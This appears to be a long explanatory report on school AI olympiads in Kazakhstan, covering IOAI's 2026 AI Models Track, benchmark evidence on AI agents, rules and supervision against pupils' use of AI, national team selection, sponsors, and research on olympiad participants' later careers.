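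FAIO's medal cut-offs are unknown, and IOAI's fractions may be a poor guide to them because FAIO gives its medals to teams. IOAI's closest equivalent is its team challenge, which awards trophies but no medals and has a new format every year. In 2024, teams used AI tools to make an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star's song, and in 2025 they programmed robots. A music video can't be scored with F1 on test data, so people have to judge it. If FAIO's final includes a project, part of the result may also depend on a jury's opinion.

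## What AI systems can do on such tasks and what contests allow

In August 2026, IOAI set up a separate competition for AI systems, the AI Models Track. Under its rules, IOAI released the students' tasks to entrants through Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests, when each individual round began in Astana. Entrants had a six-hour window on 4 August and another on 6 August, with three tasks in each.

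FAIO has no known equivalent of the IOAI track, so that track is the closest available test of how an AI system would do in a school contest of this kind.

### Who could enter and what help they had

IOAI's *AI Model Track*, a page for prospective entrants, uses "AI system" to mean a model together with the software that lets it write and run code. Such a system, often called an agent, can train a model, read the score, change its program and try again without waiting for a person.

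Each organisation could enter up to three systems, at most one of them closed to the public. The first was free and each additional one cost €25,000, though sponsors got two free. A company with more than 500 employees could enter more, because IOAI counted each business unit under its own vice-president as a separate organisation. IOAI reported interest from "several major AI labs" but named none, and the final list of entrants is unknown.

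An operator entered a short opening prompt, and a second prompt if the system stopped, both supplied by IOAI. The operator could watch the output and restart a failed service but could not correct or debug the solution, and the system had to submit its own work.

The AI systems had much more freedom. IOAI asked organisations to declare any use of the internet, search tools, private tools or several agents at once, which suggests it allowed all of these. Organisations ran their systems on their own hardware, with no limit on its size. Only the finished solution had to run on Kaggle's standard machine, with one graphics processor.

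Each system could make 50 submissions per task, and each submission was meant to run in under half an hour. At half an hour each, all 150 submissions for the three tasks would take 75 hours of computing. A system could use them all only if its solutions ran quickly or Kaggle ran many at once.

### Why the results are hard to compare with the students'

IOAI doesn't seem to have published the results. Its timetable allowed three weeks from 10 August for further submissions, then up to three more for the technical report, the jury and the board, which would have put the announcement around 21 September. Checking may have taken longer, since organisations had a few weeks to hand over a full record of each run and the jury had up to four more to study it.

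Even a published ranking would give only part of the results, because IOAI promised to release each system's percentile among the AI entrants but not its score. If only four systems entered, the best of them could win gold with a poor solution. Organisations also had 48 hours after seeing their percentiles to choose a pseudonym, though they would then lose any medal. A company with a weak result would have had good reason to do this, so the named entries may look better than the whole field.

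Another problem is that IOAI measured each system against the best AI score on the task, not the best student score. Suppose the baseline has an accuracy of 60%, the best AI system 75% and the best student 90%. The AI system would get 50 points on a scale from the baseline to the best student score, but 100 on a scale from the baseline to the best AI score.

The points students needed for each medal are also unknown, so there is no way to tell how many an AI system would have needed for gold. AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int'l AI Olympiad debut* (2026) reports 37 gold, 73 silver and 110 bronze medals. That is slightly fewer than the 2025 proportions would give for the 473 students TÜBİTAK counted, but it fits a field of about 440, and some of the 473 may have competed only in GAITE. A student gold therefore meant finishing in roughly the top 8%.

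IOAI planned to publish the 2026 tasks and data within six weeks of the contest. Anyone could then fill this gap by running a current agent on the tasks and scoring it on the students' scale. The medal cut-offs would still have to come from IOAI, which reserved the right to make any official comparison with humans.

### Evidence from other contests

An OpenAI system would have placed sixth among the 330 contestants at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). It competed in an online track with the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the pupils. OpenAI combined several general-purpose models and did not train one specially for the contest.

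Systems that anyone can download have since reached that level too. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, did this by giving the models more computation for each problem. More computation costs more, so a pupil with a home computer might not be able to match a laboratory's gold-medal result.

Cheaper models still do fairly well. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ranks 47 of them on IOI tasks, and 33 score 45% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in 36th place, scores 40.28% at a listed cost of $0.24, while a model that scores 45% has a listed cost of $12.89. A pupil could therefore get much of the performance of a far more expensive model for very little money.

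Programming scores are an imperfect guide to how well an agent does machine learning tasks, which also require it to explore data, wait for training and decide when a result is good enough. Researchers have built separate tests for this work, including OpenAI's MLE-bench. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), which adapts MLE-bench's approach to a spaceflight problem, describes it as a set of 75 past Kaggle contests. The agent gets the contest description, the data and a server that checks its submissions. It receives a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have earned that medal under Kaggle's rules.

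MLE-bench groups its tasks by how long a human would need to complete them, with easy tasks taking under two hours, medium tasks two to ten hours, and hard tasks more than ten. IOAI allows about two hours per task, so its tasks would fall near the border between easy and medium. An agent's results on those two groups are therefore the most useful for judging a school contest. These results can still mislead because the tasks come from old Kaggle contests, and a model's training data may include discussions of the winning solutions.

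Another test, AIRS-Bench, uses 20 tasks from recent research papers in fields such as language, mathematics and bioinformatics. In the version that *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes, an agent has 24 hours on an H200, a powerful graphics processor. That is four times as long as an IOAI session. The score depends on how close the agent comes to the best published result, after a conversion that gives more weight to progress near the top:

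φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|

Here s is the agent's score and s_opt is the best possible score. If the metric is accuracy, s_opt is 1, so an improvement from 0.50 to 0.90 adds 0.70 to φ, while an improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 1. The second step raises accuracy by less but removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. IOAI's 2025 formula would have given the first step more than four times as many points as the second, so an agent that excels at gaining the last few percent would stand out less at a school olympiad.

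The strongest AI systems of 2026 could probably win a student medal at IOAI, though this is a guess because nobody has published their scores on the students' scale. In 2025, an OpenAI system beat nearly all the students at IOI. Some IOAI tasks also need little more than the right standard tools. One was the painting task from Beijing, which an agent with 50 attempts would have a good chance of solving.

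### What help pupils may use

In May 2025, IOAI's scientific committee announced in *Second version of the contest rules is here* that contestants at that year's olympiad would have ChatGPT 4o on the contest platform. They could use it to find bugs, improve their code and ask questions. The committee left out DeepSeek R1 and more advanced models because it considered them "too powerful for the educational objectives of the IOAI".

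By August, IOAI had settled on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, and capped the amount of text each contestant could exchange with it. IOAI banned all other chatbots and code assistants and limited contestants to a list of approved websites. Every contestant had the same weak assistant, so having a paid subscription at home gave no advantage.

It is unclear whether these limits still applied in 2026. IOAI issued new rules for that year's student contests, and a model chosen in 2025 would have been badly out of date. The committee could have deliberately kept an old model, allowed a stronger one and set harder tasks, or banned AI help.

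FAIO's rules on AI help are unknown for both the qualifying round and the final. Neither Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools nor Alpha News mentioned a ban or a permitted tool in 2025. The final is held in person, which would make a ban easier to enforce, but the organisers may let teams use a chatbot there.

Some contests allow any technology. A US government AI challenge for schools encourages teams to use any kind, including large language models, according to the Department of Energy Office of Science's *Official Rules and Permission Forms*. Teams tackle a problem in their community and can present an app or a website. The challenge has no hidden test set, so a chatbot can't simply produce the highest score.

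### How to supervise an online round

Any limit on AI help depends on someone checking it. One example is a team programming contest in Almaty that lists Fizmat, probably RFMSH, among its partners. In its online qualifying round, each participant must give the supervision software access to their microphone and screen, according to Beyond Curriculum's *About the Competition*. Teammates may talk to each other over Discord or Skype, but not to other teams. The best 40 teams advance to the final, where each team of up to three shares one computer.

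Screen access would reveal a chatbot open in a browser, and the microphone would pick up a conversation with someone else in the room. Neither would detect a pupil silently reading answers from a phone next to the keyboard. A camera would help, but Beyond Curriculum doesn't mention one.

Other contests supervise contestants in person. At the first Asia-Pacific AI olympiad, held remotely on 27 June 2026, independent invigilators were present at the Philippine site for all six hours, according to Asia Research News' *Team Philippines wins gold, places 6th overall at first Asia-Pacific AI Olympiad* (2026). The organisers also watched all the official sites at once over Zoom. Contestants had no breaks, which removed an easy chance to consult a phone outside the room.

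The 2026 rules of IATI, an informatics tournament, are easier to follow. Online teams must gather in one place, such as a school computer room or a hotel conference room, with at least one supervisor present throughout. This works well if the supervisor is honest, but a teacher from the team's own school wants the team to do well, which is probably why the Asia-Pacific organisers used independent invigilators.

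FAIO could use either approach, though the size of its qualifying round would make it a lot of work. If 1,500 pupils did enter in 2026 in teams of up to three, there were at least 500 teams. To reduce the work, the organisers could record every team's screens but check only the recordings of the 50 or so teams that qualified and a few just below the cut-off, in case a place became free.

### What a result can still show

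The case against an unsupervised round is that organisers can't tell from a score whether a team did the work itself. This holds even if nobody has cheated, and there are no reports of cheating at FAIO. Suppose an AI agent can get 80 out of 100 points from one opening prompt. A team with 80 points may then have three skilled members or none, and a team that worked without AI and got 70 would lose its place to a team that added nothing to the agent's work.

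The IOAI track would be good evidence on this point if its results were public. Its rules allow a person only to start the system, which is close to the worst case for a home contest, where a pupil pastes in the task and waits. An expensive run on a company's own hardware would be weaker evidence, since few pupils could pay for one. IOAI asked entrants to report the cost in dollars, the time per solution and the amount of text processed, both to break ties on quality and to learn how much work a model can do at a given cost. These figures may be more useful to school contests than the medals.

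FAIO's supervised, in-person final solves part of the problem. Medals are awarded after it, so the Novosibirsk bronze doesn't depend on what happened in the qualifying round. But the final doesn't help the teams that never reached it, perhaps nine out of ten in 2026. The organisers could compare each finalist's results in the two rounds. A large drop in Almaty would be a reason to re-examine the first round, but not proof, because a team can also have a bad day or meet an unfamiliar kind of task.

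Organisers can also set tasks that assume everyone uses AI. The contest then measures how well a team directs the tool, checks its work and improves on it. This is only worthwhile if good teams can score well above what the tool achieves alone, which organisers could check by running a current agent on each draft task. They would have to drop any task that the agent solves completely. New models arrive every few months, so a task that passed the check in spring might fail it by autumn.

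Contests can also adapt by marking the explanation as well as the result. DOE Office of Science's *Requirements and Deliverables* says the US challenge gives credit for describing how a team built and tested its solution, including "setbacks, and improvements". But a polished report by itself is weak evidence that a pupil did the work, since each AI system in the IOAI track had to write a technical report on its own solutions within 30 minutes of the end of the day. Pupils who didn't understand their solution would find it harder to answer a few questions in person that they hadn't prepared for.

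According to FAIO's stated aims, the 2025 edition was meant to develop pupils' skills and the first was for beginners. Others may therefore feel that none of this matters much, because a pupil who hands the task to an agent mainly loses a chance to learn. But educational aims can also justify restricting AI, and IOAI cited its own as the reason for excluding the stronger models. There is no evidence on whether FAIO teams learn more with or without AI help.

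Contests that teach usually select as well. *Inside the 2025 International Olympiad of AI* (2025), published by MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes IOAI's purpose as finding and celebrating "the next superstars in AI". Under the selection criteria for Russia's IOAI team, reaching the FAIO final is enough to earn a pupil an invitation to the national selection. A Russian pupil can therefore earn that invitation in the qualifying round, before any supervised contest in Almaty has begun.

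## What taking part leads to, for students and for Kazakhstan

Russia is the only country known to count a FAIO result towards selection for its IOAI team. The result can only earn a pupil an invitation to compete for a place. Varvara Gnedykh, the bronze medallist from Novosibirsk, was in tenth grade in October 2026, so if Russia keeps the rule for 2027, the invitation could still help her reach the next IOAI, scheduled for 4 to 10 July 2027 in Singapore.

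There is no evidence that Kazakhstan's selectors take FAIO results into account, although the contest takes place in Almaty.

### How Kazakhstan chooses its national team

In 2025, students competed for places on the national team in a separate contest called AI Olymp. According to Astana Hub, a technology park and the contest's main partner, the Competitive Programming Federation ran it with DSML.KZ, a community of data specialists. El.kz reported that 40 students from grades 9 to 12 took part in two five-hour rounds. Half of them received medals, and the best 12 went to a training camp, after which the organisers formed the team for Beijing.

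That team probably had eight members, since it won seven medals and one certificate. If so, two-thirds of the pupils at the camp made the team, but only one in five of the AI Olymp participants did.

The 2026 team prepared for a year, with several stages of selection and intensive training camps, DKNews.kz reported. One of its silver medallists, Abu Kanabek, attends RFMSH, but it is unclear whether he entered his school's own olympiad. Selectors would also find a FAIO result hard to use, because a team score doesn't show which of the three pupils contributed most.

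### Research placements and university

A good result can also lead to research experience. In March 2025, the Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools held their first AI olympiad for pupils across the network. The Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University gave three of the winners grants for its summer research programme, where pupils work with the institute's data scientists (ISSAI, 2025). Other applicants could pay to take part or compete for a grant through a selection process that ended with an interview.

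One of the three winners, listed as Qasymqan Zhanibek from the Taldykorgan school, is probably the Zhanibek Kassymkhan who won bronze at IOAI in 2026. The school is the same, and the names differ only in order and spelling. He had already won a contest among some of the country's strongest pupils before the institute chose him, so his medal may not be due to the summer programme. The other two grant winners were not in the 2026 team, though they may have left school by then.

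No similar placement for FAIO medallists is known.

It is also unclear whether a FAIO medal helps with university admission. In an order, Kazakhstan's Ministry of Education and Science (2011) approved an official list of olympiads and competitions. The 2021 edition includes 30 international olympiads in school subjects, among them IOI and Almaty's Zhautykov Olympiad. FAIO and IOAI are missing because they began three years later. The government amended the order again in April 2025 and may have added one or both. Even if FAIO is now on the list, that wouldn't prove that a medal earns a student a university place.

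Some Kazakh contests lead directly to a funded degree. The main prize at a regional contest for eleventh-graders was four years of study, according to Amanzholov University's *Regional Informatics Olympiad* (2026). Only 47 pupils took part, so a school-leaver who mainly wants a funded degree may have a better chance at a small contest like this than at a large international one.

### How IOAI came to Astana

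MBZUAI was due to host IOAI 2026 in Abu Dhabi, but by March war in the Middle East was disrupting events in the United Arab Emirates. Fortune (2026) reported that the organisers of Token2049, a cryptocurrency conference planned for Dubai in late April, had postponed it until 2027. On 21 March, IOAI's chair, Elena Marinova, announced the move to Astana in *IOAI 2026 to be hosted in Kazakhstan*. Her reasons included safety, simple visas, government support and the chance to keep the August dates. The Competitive Programming Federation had also hosted large contests, including the world finals of ICPC, a programming contest for university students.

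The federation had about four months to prepare. Students had a month, with three practice tasks that didn't count towards the result, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026). In one, a program had to identify a hidden animal among roughly 1,400 with at most 15 yes-or-no questions. Eleven would be enough if each one halved the remaining animals, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, so the limit of 15 left room for a few questions that split them less evenly.

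In the team challenge, students first programmed robots in a simulation. The ten best teams then adapted their programs to real robots for a live final. A program that works in a simulation can fail on a real robot because a wheel may slip or light may shine into the camera.

### Kazakhstan's results at IOAI

Kazakhstan won one more medal in Astana in 2026 than in Beijing in 2025, but one fewer gold. The 2025 figures come from El.kz's *Kazakh school students win 7 medals at International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* and The Times of Central Asia, and the 2026 figures come from DKNews.kz and TÜBİTAK.

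| | Beijing 2025 | Astana 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 3 | 2 |
| Silver | 1 | 2 |
| Bronze | 3 | 4 |
| All medals | 7 | 8 |
| Students from all countries | 310 | 473 |
| Unofficial position | Joint second by gold medals | Sixth |

The two results are about equally good. With three points for a gold, two for a silver and one for a bronze, Kazakhstan gets 14 points in both years. It fell from joint second to sixth, but each country wins so few golds that one student can move a team several places.

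Kazakhstan's best individual result was in 2026, when Dauzhan Beketov from Lyceum No. 165 in Almaty came second overall. He was the first student from the country to finish in the top three.

Luck is unlikely to explain eight medals out of eight. About half the contestants win a medal, so eight average contestants would all win one only about once in 256 attempts (0.5⁸). The team may have gained a little from competing at home, without a long flight or a change of time zone. Two years of results from at most 16 students show that Kazakhstan can train a strong team, but they reveal very little about AI teaching in its ordinary schools.

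### What the state and the sponsors want

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev opened the olympiad in Astana. He linked it to his goal of making Kazakhstan a fully digital state within three years and to 2026 being the country's official Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence. He acknowledged that Kazakhstan was only at the start of this process, The Times of Central Asia reported.

The government plans to train far more people in AI than take part in any olympiad. Its AI-Sana programme is meant to train 650,000 university students, and a wider target is to train one million people over five years, according to The Astana Times's *Hosting Global AI Olympiad, Kazakhstan Looks Beyond Competition* (2026). The national team has eight members, and even the FAIO final probably had fewer than 150 pupils. Contests this small can matter to the economy only if their best participants go on to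 do exceptional work or if the contests encourage many other pupils to study AI.

Kaspi.kz, a Kazakh payments and online shopping company, was IOAI's general partner in Astana. The company said it took this role because Kazakhstan needs talented programmers, engineers and researchers to keep producing technology such as Kaspi's AI assistant. This explanation comes from Время's *Все восемь участников сборной Казахстана завоевали медали на IOAI 2026* (2026), which reads much like an advertisement for Kaspi.

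Sponsors also have a more direct interest in recruitment. Anuar Aimoldin, a member of IOAI's scientific committee, told Время that these events let companies get noticed by the world's strongest young talents. Astana Hub (2026) listed Google and Huawei among the global partners, along with Jane Street, IMC and HRT, three trading firms that compete to hire good mathematicians and programmers. A student who joins one of these firms may have an excellent career without contributing to Kazakhstan's AI industry.

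Kaspi and Freedom Holding, a financial group, also supported cash bonuses for the team. Each gold medallist was to receive 6.5 million tenge (about $14,000), each silver medallist 4.3 million and each bronze medallist 2.2 million. The bonuses for the eight medals total 30.4 million tenge, or about $65,000. By comparison, a team that placed third at FAIO in 2025 received 100,000 tenge.

### What became of earlier olympiad participants

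Kazakhstan's officials and sponsors assume that olympiads help build a country's talent. FAIO and IOAI are too new to test this assumption. A pupil who reached the first FAIO final in November 2024, while in grade 11, would be at most in the second year of university at the end of 2026.

The best evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in 1959. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. They looked up who had earned a doctorate in mathematics and counted each person's publications and citations up to 2015. IMO contestants solve six problems worth seven points each, so scores run from 0 to 42. Agarwal and Gaule related them to later careers with a regression that can be written as:

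Outcome = β × IMO score + effect of the year + effect of the country + error

The number β is the average change in the outcome for each additional point. The year term adjusts for some olympiads being harder than others, and the country term adjusts for differences between countries, such as the quality of their universities.

Each additional point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A participant who scored ten points higher was therefore about ten percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate, a large difference given that only 22% of all participants earned one.

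The Fields Medal is the most famous prize in mathematics. IMO gold medallists with a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win it as people with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. But only about nine of the participants (0.2%) won it, so one or two more winners in either group could change the ratio considerably.

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) traced the 100 best scorers from each of five science olympiads held in 2000. Of these 500 people, 58% earned a doctorate. The share was 65% for mathematics but only 46% for informatics, perhaps because good programmers can find interesting, well-paid work without one. Informatics is closer to AI than mathematics is, so a study of AI olympiads that counted only doctorates could miss many successful careers in companies.

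Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang also counted science prizes. In the 2024 draft, olympiad participants had won 5% of major prizes, and medallists won them at ten times the rate of graduates from the world's ten leading universities. In the 2025 version, medallists had won 10% of the "most prestigious" prizes, at twenty times the rate of top university graduates. The exact figures evidently depend on which prizes the researchers include, but both versions show a strong link between olympiad medals and science prizes.

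These results don't apply directly to FAIO medallists. Each country sends at most six students to the IMO, normally chosen through several rounds of competition, while a single school can send four teams to FAIO. A FAIO medal is therefore probably a much weaker sign of future success, although nobody has measured this.

### Does a contest develop talent or only find it?

A link between olympiad scores and later careers doesn't show that olympiads help pupils. Those who do well are already able and interested in the subject, and many would probably have become scientists without entering a contest.

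*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), an earlier draft of the IMO study, tested whether winning a medal improves a student's later career. It compared participants just above a medal cut-off with those just below it, because students who score one point apart have almost the same ability. It found no evidence that those who won the medal had better careers, at least in mathematics.

This comparison is a good test of the medal's effect, but not of the effect of the olympiad as a whole. Students on both sides of the cut-off had prepared for years, travelled to the contest and met other young mathematicians. Any benefit from these experiences would be equal for both groups, so the comparison can't detect it. A medal could also matter more in Kazakhstan today than it did for those students, since it now comes with a large bonus.

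The effect of training has been easier to test. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 620 gifted students from 44 countries, all nominated by national olympiad organisations. One group took an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. The other got an equivalent textbook and a study plan. Because the students were assigned at random, differences in ability or motivation can't explain the result.

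Students offered the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on the final exam. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The gain was small partly because roughly half the students hardly took part and only 15% stayed fully engaged to the end. Agarwal and Gaule estimated that full engagement raised results by 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 75th percentile. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that the offer helped students only through their work on the course.

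The trial makes it plausible that the national team's year of training improved its results in Astana. It is weaker evidence that FAIO helps pupils, because FAIO is mainly a contest. FAIO could still help those who spend months preparing for it, but a pupil who registers, tries the online round and does nothing more probably gains little.

The organisers could measure the effect of going to the FAIO final themselves. They could ask teams that only just qualified and teams that narrowly missed out what they were studying five years later, then compare the answers. They would need little more than the results and a contact address for each entrant. In an article for the IMF (2025), Agarwal called for this kind of tracking and warned that funders without good data may support programmes with little effect.

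### Will the best students leave?

Even if olympiads develop talent, Kazakhstan may not benefit, because strong students can use their results to get into foreign universities and then stay abroad. *From Medals to Momentum* (Lee, 2025) found that in countries whose IMO results had improved, later participants were more likely to take a first degree abroad and to attend one of the world's top 100 universities. Condia, a technology news site, reports that Nigerian IMO participants from 2006 to 2021 also often built their careers abroad.

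A good argument for letting students emigrate is that IMO medallists who move to the United States do more productive research, according to earlier work that Agarwal and colleagues summarise. But the benefit is to science as a whole, and the government that paid for the training camps may gain little from it.

Another reply is that the chance to study abroad makes younger pupils work harder, including those who later stay. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, published this argument in an article about a scholarship programme, citing growing interest in the programme's own preparatory courses. More sign-ups suggest that pupils respond to the opportunity, but they don't show whether enough of them stay to make up for those who leave.

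The older IMO data point to a different loss: many participants from low- and middle-income countries had left research altogether. They were less likely to earn a doctorate at home than participants from rich countries, but no more likely to earn one abroad. At the same IMO score, participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications than those from high-income countries. The gap was about 19% for lower-middle-income countries and 8% for upper-middle-income countries, which now include Kazakhstan.

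Possible causes include weak universities at home and better-paid work outside research. Either would support the experts in The Astana Times who said Kazakhstan's success would depend less on attracting talent than on retaining it. Medallists need a good research group or company to join, which no olympiad can provide. It is not known where Kazakhstan's own AI medallists have gone after school.

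### Who gets the chance to compete

Five of the eight members of Kazakhstan's 2026 team came from Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools, three of them from the same school in Taraz. A sixth came from RFMSH. The three grants ISSAI gave olympiad winners also went to Nazarbayev pupils, because that contest was for their network. An equally able pupil at an ordinary village school may have no teacher who knows machine learning and may never hear of these contests.

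Selective schools would be overrepresented on the team even if every pupil had the same opportunities, because they admit many of the most able children. Only two members came from schools in Almaty and none from Astana, the country's two largest cities, while the others studied in Karaganda, Semey, Taldykorgan and Taraz. Selective schools may therefore have widened access for pupils outside the two largest cities, though not for those who were not admitted.

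Private training could widen the gap between richer and poorer pupils. IOAI states that it doesn't run or charge for any training camps outside its official programme, and that attending an independent one doesn't affect selection. But a good paid camp can still help pupils score higher, and some families can't afford one.

The usual remedy is free online training, but in the 2026 trial the course helped students more if they had higher ability, lived in a capital city or came from a country with a strong olympiad tradition. Agarwal and Gaule concluded that access alone doesn't equalise opportunity. A village pupil in Kazakhstan may need a teacher or a study group as well as the course, so that someone notices if they stop studying.
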